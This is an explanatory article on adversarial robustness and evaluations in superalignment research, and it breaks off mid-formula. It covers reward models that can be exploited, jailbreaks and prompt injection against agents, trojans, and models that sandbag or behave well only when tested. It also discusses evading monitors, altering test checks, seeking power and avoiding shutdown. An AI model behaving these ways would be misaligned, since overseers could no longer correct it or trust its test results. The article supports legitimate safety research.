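# Adversarial robustness and evaluations as research directions for superalignment

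## What superalignment is, and how these two research directions entered it

Superalignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend when those systems are much more capable than humans. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, introduced the word in July 2023 as the name of a new research team. A superhuman model outperforms the best humans, either in a single domain, as chess programs have done for decades, or in most domains, which is what OpenAI had in mind.

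Adversarial robustness and evaluations are both relevant to this problem. Adversarial robustness is how well a system behaves as intended on inputs chosen to make it fail. Evaluations are tests and test environments that show what a system can do and whether people can trust it. Both are older than superalignment, and developers use them on ordinary chatbots. They matter more as models improve, because people who can no longer check a model's work themselves need another reason to trust it.

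OpenAI's grant notice *Superalignment Fast Grants* gives the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. Part of the difficulty is length, since one reviewer reading, say, 200 lines an hour would need about two and a half working years to finish. A company could get through the code faster by hiring more reviewers, but none of them would understand code that is beyond the best programmers alive.

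### Why human ratings stop being enough

Developers mostly shape the behaviour of language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict how a person would rate any given answer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

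maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(P_θ ‖ P_sft)

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and r(x, y) is the predicted rating. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from its state before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The formula accounts for the answer's quality only through r, which is no more reliable than the judgements used to train it.

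An overseer is a person or model whose judgement trains or checks another model, such as an engineer who rates a coding assistant's output. Huang and colleagues describe two ways the overseer's judgement can fail. The task may become so complex that even experts cannot label answers reliably, or the model may become so much better than the experts that they cannot see the flaws in its output. They treat the resulting labels as noisy, and define superalignment as learning from such labels in a scalable way.

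Noise is the less serious half of the problem because more ratings can average it out. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes noise from systematic error. Let R* be the true quality of an answer and R the overseer's rating. If the model can predict the gap between R and R*, training on R teaches it to exploit the gap. Anthropic compares this to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks even when the student knows they are flawed. In the million-line case, if reviewers approved any code that passed the checks they could run, they would be training the model to pass those checks, regardless of what else the code does.

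In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) also expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap between system and overseer widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they do not rely on human overseers alone.

### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI announced its response on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a team with four years to solve the core technical problems and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI system that does alignment research, run it at great scale, and use it to work out how to align its more capable successors, instead of trying to align a superintelligence directly.

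To trust that first automated researcher, OpenAI proposed three steps:

1. Find a training signal that works on tasks too hard for people to judge. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems (OpenAI's term is scalable oversight), and the team would study how models carry what they learn from supervised tasks over to unsupervised ones.
2. Validate the resulting model by automating two searches, one for problematic behaviour and one for problematic internals.
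3. Stress-test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the team's techniques detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

OpenAI used "robustness" in the second step as its label for the search for problematic behaviour. From the beginning, then, the word meant a kind of testing as well as a property of the model, and the two research directions were hard to separate. The third step uses deliberately misaligned models, which researchers now call model organisms, to check whether the tests work. When the second step finds nothing wrong, either the model is sound or the search is weak. Planting a known fault and checking whether the search finds it helps to distinguish these cases, at least for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

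Robustness also matters in the first step, although OpenAI did not list it there. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published a few months earlier by the research organisation FAR AI, points out that most alignment schemes depend on helper systems to train or validate the main one. If a model in training can fool its helper, the training signal rewards it for doing so.

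In an interview that summer, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan raised an obvious objection to the plan. He said that a system able to do this research must be clever, creative, good at planning and well informed about misalignment, which already sounds dangerous. He asked what would be left for the system to solve if the team could align it. Leike answered that nobody knows in which order models acquire such skills, but that developers can measure them. They can test how good a model is at deceiving people, or at copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company, and compare that with how useful it is for research. This is a fair reply, but it makes the plan's safety depend on the quality of the tests. Leike also said that for superintelligence he would want much more confidence than a set of empirical evaluations can give, perhaps from some kind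 of formal verification, and that he did not know what that would look like.

### The grants, and the end of the team

In December 2023 OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to offer $10 million for outside research on the problem. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year $150,000 fellowship. OpenAI set out research questions for three directions: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), scalable oversight, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. It then listed "adversarial robustness, evals and testbeds" among further directions, for which it gave no questions.

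The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company described the change as integrating the work more closely with its research teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never came close to receiving the promised share of computing power. One of them said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Fortune (2024) reported that by August more safety researchers had left, including Collin Burns, a contributor to the grants programme.

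Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, answered Leike with a statement. Kahn read it as a turn towards testing the models then under development and away from theories about making later ones safe. Such a turn favoured evaluations but did less for the original question, since a test that people can grade today may be useless on a model whose answers they cannot grade. In its survey of the field for 2025, Arb Research found a robustness team among OpenAI's safety teams but no named successor to the Superalignment team.

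### Who has carried the work since

Other organisations had meanwhile added the two directions to their own agendas. Anthropic's 2025 recommendations list open problems for outside researchers, with separate entries for adversarial robustness, evaluating capabilities and evaluating alignment. The same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) puts the adversarial machine learning group first and marks four of the group's five areas as favourites.

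These agendas differ in the level of AI ability they target. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. They justify this by assuming that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so developers can test each approach as they go. Open Philanthropy asked for techniques that would keep working far beyond human level, and was "far from confident" that any existing ones do. It reasoned that most existing techniques work only while the AI cannot completely outsmart its overseers. For instance, a system that can tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave could defeat a scheme that relies on testing.

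The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also set up The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research. In 2026 OpenAI gave it $7.5 million, about £5.6 million of a total above £27 million. OpenAI did so partly because the field will need people who have worked on other approaches if today's dominant methods do not scale, according to *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. UK AISI's list of open questions for the project includes a benchmark of realistic alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. Such a benchmark would identify the problems that general progress in AI will not solve by itself. In November 2026, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also began letting four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from within the company.

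### Terms for evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. For example, evaluators might give a model unpublished programming tasks and count the correct solutions. The result means little unless they also use prompting, tools or training to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model can also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability.

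A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Evaluators might give a model a programming task, leave the file of automatic checks editable, and record how often the model alters the checks instead of fixing the program. Open Philanthropy (2025) also distinguishes what a model can do from what it "decides to do" in the guide to its call for proposals.

The two kinds of test support different arguments for safety. If a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm, its inclinations hardly matter, and a capability evaluation can be enough to show that it is safe. Shah and colleagues call this an inability case. If the model has the ability, the argument has to rest on its propensities or on outside safeguards. Anthropic's hard case is how to justify widely releasing a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory.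 Good behaviour in tests is evidence of safety only to the extent that the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

A testbed is a controlled setting in which the right answer is known, so researchers can score a method. Anthropic describes a way to test oversight methods in such a setting. Researchers start from a true reward R*, add systematic errors to get a faulty reward R, and make sure the model understands those errors, such as by describing them in its instructions. They then train the model on R, with or without the oversight method under study, and score it on R*. For example, a grader for school mathematics could accept any answer that ends in a confident summary. Researchers would then use the answer key to check whether the trained model still solves the problems. Passing this test does not establish that a method will work on tasks without an answer key.

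### Terms for robustness

An adversarial input is one that a person or program chooses in order to make a system fail. A familiar example is a jailbreak, an oddly worded request that gets a chatbot to answer a question it would normally refuse. In superalignment, the attacker may itself be an AI system. Anthropic's list includes a sophisticated model that tries to get past a weaker model that monitors it.

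Red-teaming is a search, by people or models, for inputs or situations that cause a system to fail. For example, a developer might pay specialists to spend a week trying to break a model before release. Open Philanthropy describes it as a contest in which a blue team tries to make a system follow a safety specification very reliably and a red team looks for cases where it doesn't. A real attacker may put in far more effort than any hired team, so Shah and colleagues give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

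An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. If a filter blocks certain words, an adaptive attacker learns which ones and rephrases. A defence tested only against older, fixed attacks may score well because the attackers knew nothing about it. *Toward Meaningful Progress in Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* (2025) attributes much of the field's past lack of progress to such defences, which relied on obscurity and "ultimately proved ineffective".

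The usual score is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targeted behaviours that an attack elicits at least once. Suppose red-teamers try each of 100 forbidden requests ten times and succeed 50 times, each time on a different request. The rate is 5% per attempt but 50% per targeted behaviour. Definitions of success also vary. Open Philanthropy prefers to count cases in which the model competently pursues the forbidden goal, excluding those in which the attack merely confuses it.

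All these terms depend on the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. If L(x) is the harm a model does on input x, average-case performance is the expected value of L(x) over an ordinary distribution of requests, and worst-case performance is the maximum of L(x) over every input the model could receive. A model that fails on one request in a million has excellent average-case performance. But at 100 million requests a day, it still fails about 100 times daily, and an attacker who knows a failing input can repeat it at will.

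A model's worst behaviour can occur without an attacker. Open Philanthropy cares more about inputs that set off misaligned behaviour by accident than about those that ask for harm outright. Nobody can try every input of either kind, so the worst behaviour a red team finds is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave.

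## Arguments for and against treating worst-case behaviour as central

Modern chatbots usually do what their developers intend, but people who work on superalignment give three main reasons for concentrating on the worst a model can do. These concern the overseer that trains the model, the harm a single failure could do, and the chance that a model behaves well only when someone is checking.

### The overseer as a target

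The first argument generalises Anthropic's example of the clever student who learns to get high marks for flawed answers:

1. The overseer gives some bad outputs high scores.
2. Training is a search for high scores, and a strong enough search will find some of those outputs.
3. So the overseer must be robust to the model it is training.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that if gaming the overseer becomes hard enough, doing what people actually want becomes the better way to get a high score. Much research on image classifiers considers only changes too small for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Mazeika drop that limit because there may be no person watching to notice an odd input.

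Overseers almost certainly make mistakes. In its 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI said it knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. The search for an overseer's mistakes need not be clever, because the "adversary" may be just the training algorithm, which adjusts the model's weights in small steps towards a higher score.

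It is less certain that training will reach the errors. An essay by FAR AI rates this risk for several ways of aligning a main system with the help of another system, but the ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit its helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, such as RLHF | Medium | High | High |
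| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification, in which an imitating model answers hard questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Training a model to imitate people gives it little incentive to deceive, since it only has to match what they did. But imitation stops at about human ability, so it is of limited use for building superhuman models. Auditing tools look fairly safe because their results do not feed directly into training, but FAR AI expects the results to have some indirect influence on it. A company that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed audit. It will adjust the training and try again, and each retry is another chance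 to produce a model that passes because the audit missed the fault. Evaluations therefore need to be robust for the same reason that reward models do, though less urgently.

Developers can avoid this conclusion by limiting how hard the model optimizes against a flawed overseer. FAR AI prefers this kind of fault-tolerant design to making the helpers robust, a problem on which many researchers had made only modest progress. One version takes several answers from a model that imitates people and keeps the highest-scoring one, so the result stays close to what a person might have written. Another periodically returns the model to an earlier state and retrains it under the current overseer, which means a trick can work on the overseer once as long as it doesn't keep working. But a model that stays close to human demonstrations has less room to surpass them, so the more a developer wants superhuman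 performance, the harder it is to avoid needing a robust overseer.

### One failure is enough

The second reason concerns failures that nobody can undo:

1. A model with a good average can still fail, and heavy use gives it many chances to.
2. Some failures are permanent, so people cannot learn from them and try again.
3. So good average performance does not protect against permanent failure.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose a model makes 10,000 independent decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. With four nines, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A fifth nine lowers it to about 10%, and a sixth to about 1%. On a simple model of random failures, each extra nine makes the average wait for a catastrophe ten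 times longer. Improving reliability is therefore still worthwhile well beyond the level that would be good enough for an ordinary product.

One rough formula for risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce the risk from a leak by using safer chemicals, building far from towns or giving workers protective clothing, and they can clean up afterwards. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the formula would put no limit on the risk. Adversarial robustness reduces vulnerability, so it is one of several remedies, which also include giving a model fewer permissions.

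Only a small part of what a model does can cause permanent harm. FAR AI imagines a driverless car whose reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash. By mistake, it also gives +3 for repeatedly circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker can use this to waste the passenger's time, but crashing would still lower the car's reward. FAR AI would therefore consider robustness solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still trick them into bad trades.

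The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a similar boundary in his 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees*. He wanted a model that performs well on average and never behaves unacceptably, even on extremely rare inputs. Unacceptable behaviour includes undermining safeguards or manipulating the operators. This standard is far less than perfection, but it is still hard to meet because ordinary training gives little information about inputs that almost never come up. He was particularly concerned about correlated failures, since copies of one model can all go wrong in the same situation. My calculation with 10,000 separate decisions does not account for that danger.

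Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that no real system reaches zero risk, because there will always be adversaries and unforeseen events. The argument for treating worst-case behaviour as central supports lowering the failure rate and adding other protections. But if people cannot tolerate even one failure and cannot rule one out, the argument provides no level of reliability at which a model is safe enough to release.

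### Good behaviour under observation

The argument from concealment starts from Open Philanthropy's worry about systems that recognise tests:

1. A capable model may be able to tell a test from real use.
2. If it has aims that its developers would reject, behaving well during tests helps it keep them.
3. So good test results fit both a trustworthy model and one that is waiting, and the search for failures must reach situations that ordinary tests miss.

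Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only when they were being monitored. They also point to trojans, which are models that behave normally until a secret condition appears. Researchers have made them by editing a model's weights or by planting examples in its training data. A system can therefore pass its tests with the bad behaviour intact. But in both cases people put the behaviour there on purpose, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training would produce it.

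Concealment would also be difficult. FAR AI notes that a model might have only partial information about a single final check and would have no chance to practise for it. Training repeatedly against the same check is riskier because it can hide a weakness without removing it, even in a system with no aims. FAR AI cites a 2017 finding by Papernot and colleagues that image classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes withstood the usual attacks but still misclassified adversarial images made for a different classifier.

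A tester may also be unable to create the input that matters. For example, nobody can easily fake a world in which a model has already taken control of its own servers. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, tried to address this problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, also from 2019. In his scheme, the adversary only has to describe a kind of input. The overseer then estimates how likely the model is to meet such an input in use, and how likely it is to behave unacceptably if it does. Training penalises the product of the two. The second estimate is hard to make because the overseer can't watch the model respond to a real example. Hubinger expected this to need much better tools for understanding a model's internals.

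### Whether scale will bring robustness

The most common objection is that models will become robust on their own as they improve. Most known adversarial inputs work because the system misunderstands something about the world. Systems that understand more should make fewer such mistakes, and training on broader data has already made image classifiers harder to fool. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that a more intelligent model could avoid failures more easily, although it could also do more damage.

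FAR AI doubts that this will be enough. Its researchers had beaten a superhuman Go program with an adversary trained to exploit it, so superhuman skill in one domain does not guarantee robustness. Making a system robust also seems to make it less capable. In 2022 the best image classifier with provable protection got 84% of ordinary test images right, compared with 91% for the best unprotected classifier. Unprotected classifiers had reached 84% four years earlier. The protected classifier's guaranteed accuracy was 77.8% when an attacker could make small changes to the images, and 54.6% when the changes could be three times as large. If this trade-off persists, the most capable system at any time may be one whose developers chose not to make it robust.

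Better AI will help both attackers and defenders, but defenders may eventually gain a lasting advantage. FAR AI compares the contest to the history of cryptography, in which people kept breaking new ciphers for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, is still secure in practice as far as anyone knows.

In March 2023, FAR AI guessed that there was a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. A solution that came afterwards would be too late for the helpers that train and check the first transformative systems. The objection therefore holds only if robustness is solved before those systems are built. FAR AI proposed measuring whether robustness improves with scale as fast as ability does. Researchers have to compare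 the two directly because many safety scores rise with general ability.

### Jailbreaks, misuse and Millière's argument

Another objection is that jailbreaks are a misuse problem. If someone tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, the harmful aim is that person's. A company might reasonably leave jailbreaks to its security staff while alignment researchers study what models do on their own.

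FAR AI concedes much of this. It does not expect catastrophe to result directly from someone exploiting an AI system, and it thinks an aligned system could be exploitable without being dangerous. Its main worry is that a model in training will exploit errors in a helper system, such as its reward model, which can happen without any malicious person being involved. A lesser worry is that an aligned system might be unable to restrain hostile systems that can trick it.

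In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, the philosopher Millière (2023) rejects the separation between misuse and alignment. He defines an aligned language model as one that behaves according to suitable norms, usually helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On this definition, a model open to the public must follow those norms even when users try to make it break them. Since attacks could reliably make the models of 2023 break their norms, he concludes that alignment was unsolved for those models, let alone for more capable ones.

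Millière also argues that the weakness is hard to remove. Through in-context learning, language models can learn a task from their prompt without any change to their weights. For instance, after seeing a few English sentences with French translations, a model will translate the next one. Studies of small models suggest that this works like a temporary round of training. If so, a prompt can temporarily undo a model's safety training. In one experiment that Millière cites, retraining a model's weights on as few as 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs made it break its rules in more than 99% of later tests. Longer prompts leave room for more examples, so he expects attacks to get easier as models accept longer inputs.

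Conflicts between the norms of helpfulness and harmlessness make models easier to attack. Refusing a request is often harmless but unhelpful, and an attacker can disguise a dangerous request so that refusing seems unkind. Even if developers ranked harmlessness first, the model would still have to recognise the disguised request as dangerous, and it may look nothing like the harmful requests in its training. Millière concludes that developers cannot easily fix the problem without making models much less useful. In 2023 he saw no compelling evidence that larger models would avoid it.

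Millière's claim that alignment is unsolved depends on how he defines alignment. Someone who defines it by a system's aims can accept all his evidence and still say that a tricked model has good aims. His explanation of why models can be tricked matters more, because it would apply under either definition. It is also less certain, since much of the evidence comes from toy models, as he acknowledges. The explanation concerns protections inside the model, whereas a separate filter that checks prompts and answers need not follow the user's instructions, though an attacker can target the filter too.

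Misuse is also harder to distinguish from a model's own failures when the model acts as an agent. Attackers can plant instructions in a web page that an agent is likely to read, so the agent can be attacked even when its user has asked for something harmless.

### Models that understand what people want

Some people doubt that a very capable model would need worst-case training. They argue that it would understand what its developers meant even in strange situations, so they would not have to prepare it for every input designed to make it fail. This is partly right, because a model that understands people better should make fewer unintentional mistakes and recognise more disguised requests.

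Understanding what someone wants is different from acting on it, though. A good fraudster, for example, understands the victim very well. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. If training rewards whatever the overseer approves of, a model that understands people can also win approval by exploiting what they fail to notice.

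A defender of the objection could answer that developers only have to get the model's aims right once, and its understanding will then be enough for it to behave well. FAR AI allows for something like this, since a well-aligned system might improve itself and repair its own weaknesses. But developers would have to use overseers and tests to get the aims right, and then confirm that they had succeeded. The objection depends on this step having gone well, which the arguments about overseers and concealment give reason to doubt.

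### Fallible people, working institutions

People are also easy to fool. Cults, for example, have persuaded some members to give up their possessions, liberty and even lives. Yet banks and hospitals mostly work, because they do not rely on any one person being impossible to deceive. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend similar arrangements for AI, including backup components, layers of defence, minimal permissions and separation of duties. FAR AI suggests using several helper systems that work in different ways, so that at least one may detect a problem. It also suggests preventing the main system from querying the tools that audit it.

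Layered defences are a good reason not to demand perfect robustness from every component, but they only help much if the layers fail separately. Suppose three checks each miss a certain fault 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time, but if they share a blind spot, all three miss it 10% of the time. Checks built from similar models may well share blind spots, since adversarial inputs made for one model often work on others. An attacker could also combine tricks aimed at several checks in one input. FAR AI therefore still wants a trusted core that is robust, although the core can be small.

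Banks and hospitals also provide less relevant experience than the comparison suggests, because they use people to check others of roughly similar ability, whereas superalignment would need weaker overseers to check a much more capable system. If AI systems never become robust, FAR AI thinks states might have to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, as they do with nuclear weapons. That would be unstable, because it is often hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack.

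### How researchers rank the two directions

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which areas of AI reliability and security most deserve funding. They invited 515 people, many of whom had written relevant papers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants chose familiar fields from a list of 105 areas and scored them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25 and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each scale.

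| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities, including sandbagging | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 |
| Studying misalignment through model organisms | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 | 14 |
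| Improving evaluation robustness | 25 | 3.80 | 4.07 | 15.45 | 15 |
| Output-based adversarial training | 42 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 13.68 | 5 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 4 |

In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, evaluations ranked much higher than robustness, and small changes in the ratings would not close the gap. If one of the four people who rated the importance of jailbreak defence had given it one more point, it would have risen only from 51st to 47th. A bigger problem is that different people rated different areas, so few compared evaluations with robustness directly. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers could not tell whether participants favoured their own fields.

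The low tractability scores for robustness fit FAR AI's view that many people had worked on it with modest results. The importance scores are less informative about superalignment, because respondents were asked about severe harm from AI in general, not from superhuman models specifically.

The survey results do not mean that researchers dismiss worst-case behaviour. Methods for controlling untrusted models, which the survey classed as robustness, came 15th. The high rank for evaluating deception also reflects concern about models that behave well only when observed. The participants seem to have preferred looking for such behaviour over training models against adversarial inputs.

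Participants agreed most closely about detecting hidden capabilities, which more of them rated than any other area. They disagreed most about building AI architectures that are verifiable and robust by design. Even on hidden capabilities, one participant warned that researchers might find the abilities they already suspect but have much more trouble finding those they do not expect.

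## What mathematics says about testing for rare and hidden failures

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests on a model and sees no failures. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean result rules out only those failure rates that would have made it less than 5% likely. The highest rate it leaves open is therefore:

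(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ten thousand clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about three and a half of what Hendrycks and Mazeika call nines of reliability. Over 100 million uses, that is up to 30,000 failures, although the true number could be zero. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million clean tests.

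The bound assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as those in real use. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for inputs that cause failures and then repeating them. Ordinary users can also break it by finding uses that the testers did not think of. The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the model can recognise a test, passing 10,000 tests limits only its failure rate during testing. More tests tighten the bound but do not make either assumption true.

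### Forecasting from the worst queries

When real queries resemble the test queries, developers can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model refuses in the test might get an answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than the test did.

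To forecast how much worse, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

score of the worst query among n ≈ c + d · ln n

Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the planned number of uses, and convert the result back into a probability. For example, if the worst query in 100 succeeds 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 0.1% of the time, the line predicts about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

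Jones and colleagues also found that many queries can together create a high risk even when each one is unlikely to succeed.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, it was within that range 86% of the time. Some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

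They also forecast the highest probability that a model would choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions as the developer's standing instructions varied. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the misaligned option the likelier choice, which are the questions where a developer most needs a forecast.

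The largest deployment they simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of queries popular models receive. They did not study attackers who adapt, or any other change in the kind of query. The method also works only if the dangerous tail shows up in the test. If a model misbehaves only when a particular password appears, and no test query resembles the password, the ten highest scores will not reflect the problem.

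### Estimating events too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of a failure so rare that a tester sampling inputs at random would almost never see it. The paper considers a model that always gives the same output for the same input, so the only randomness is in which input the model receives.

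One approach, importance sampling, looks for failures where they are more common and then corrects for having done so. Let D(x) be the ordinary probability of input x and G(x) its probability under a new distribution that favours failures. If F(x) is 1 when the model fails on x and 0 otherwise, then:

probability of failure = average of F(x) · D(x)/G(x), over inputs sampled from G

If the tester samples from a distribution G that makes an input 1,000 times more common than usual, a failure on that input counts for only a thousandth as much. But the tester still has to find some failing inputs, as in red-teaming. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can practically reverse. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

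Their other approach, activation extrapolation, tries to estimate a failure's probability without finding one. It uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes an input. For each of n ordinary inputs, Wu and Hilton split the activations just before the output into two parts, a and b. They then combine every a with every b and compute:

estimated probability = (number of combinations that would produce the failure) / n²

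With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. It is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, which is not quite true in real models.

Wu and Hilton used a model's output of one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as a stand-in for failure. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured the true values with about 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each estimation method roughly 65,536 runs of the model. They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises underestimates more heavily. An estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high would score 1.5.

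| Method | Average error score, 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, equivalent to random sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the model's output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activation extrapolation by recombining two parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens treated jointly | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

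Importance sampling did best, but the scores overstate the methods' accuracy. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no failing inputs for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

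Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages. If an event requires six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before, its probability is one in a million, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each stage. The method searches through activations instead of text. On the same three small models, it beat or roughly matched recombination when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. Recombination did better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more, because it mostly overestimated, so someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer recombination.

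These estimates could have uses beyond deciding whether to release a model. Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, for example, needs an estimate of how likely a model is to behave unacceptably on inputs that nobody can produce. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation in deployment some probability, and estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour on inputs drawn from it. This could in principle expose a model that behaves well only in training.

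So far, Wu and Hilton's experiments cover only single output tokens, very small models, and inputs whose tokens were chosen independently of one another. A developer could block a single dangerous token, so the worrying cases involve long answers and sequences of actions. For longer outputs, Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful full answer.

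### Behaviours that training reduces but does not remove

Lowering the probability of bad behaviour may give little protection against someone who chooses the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, represent a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

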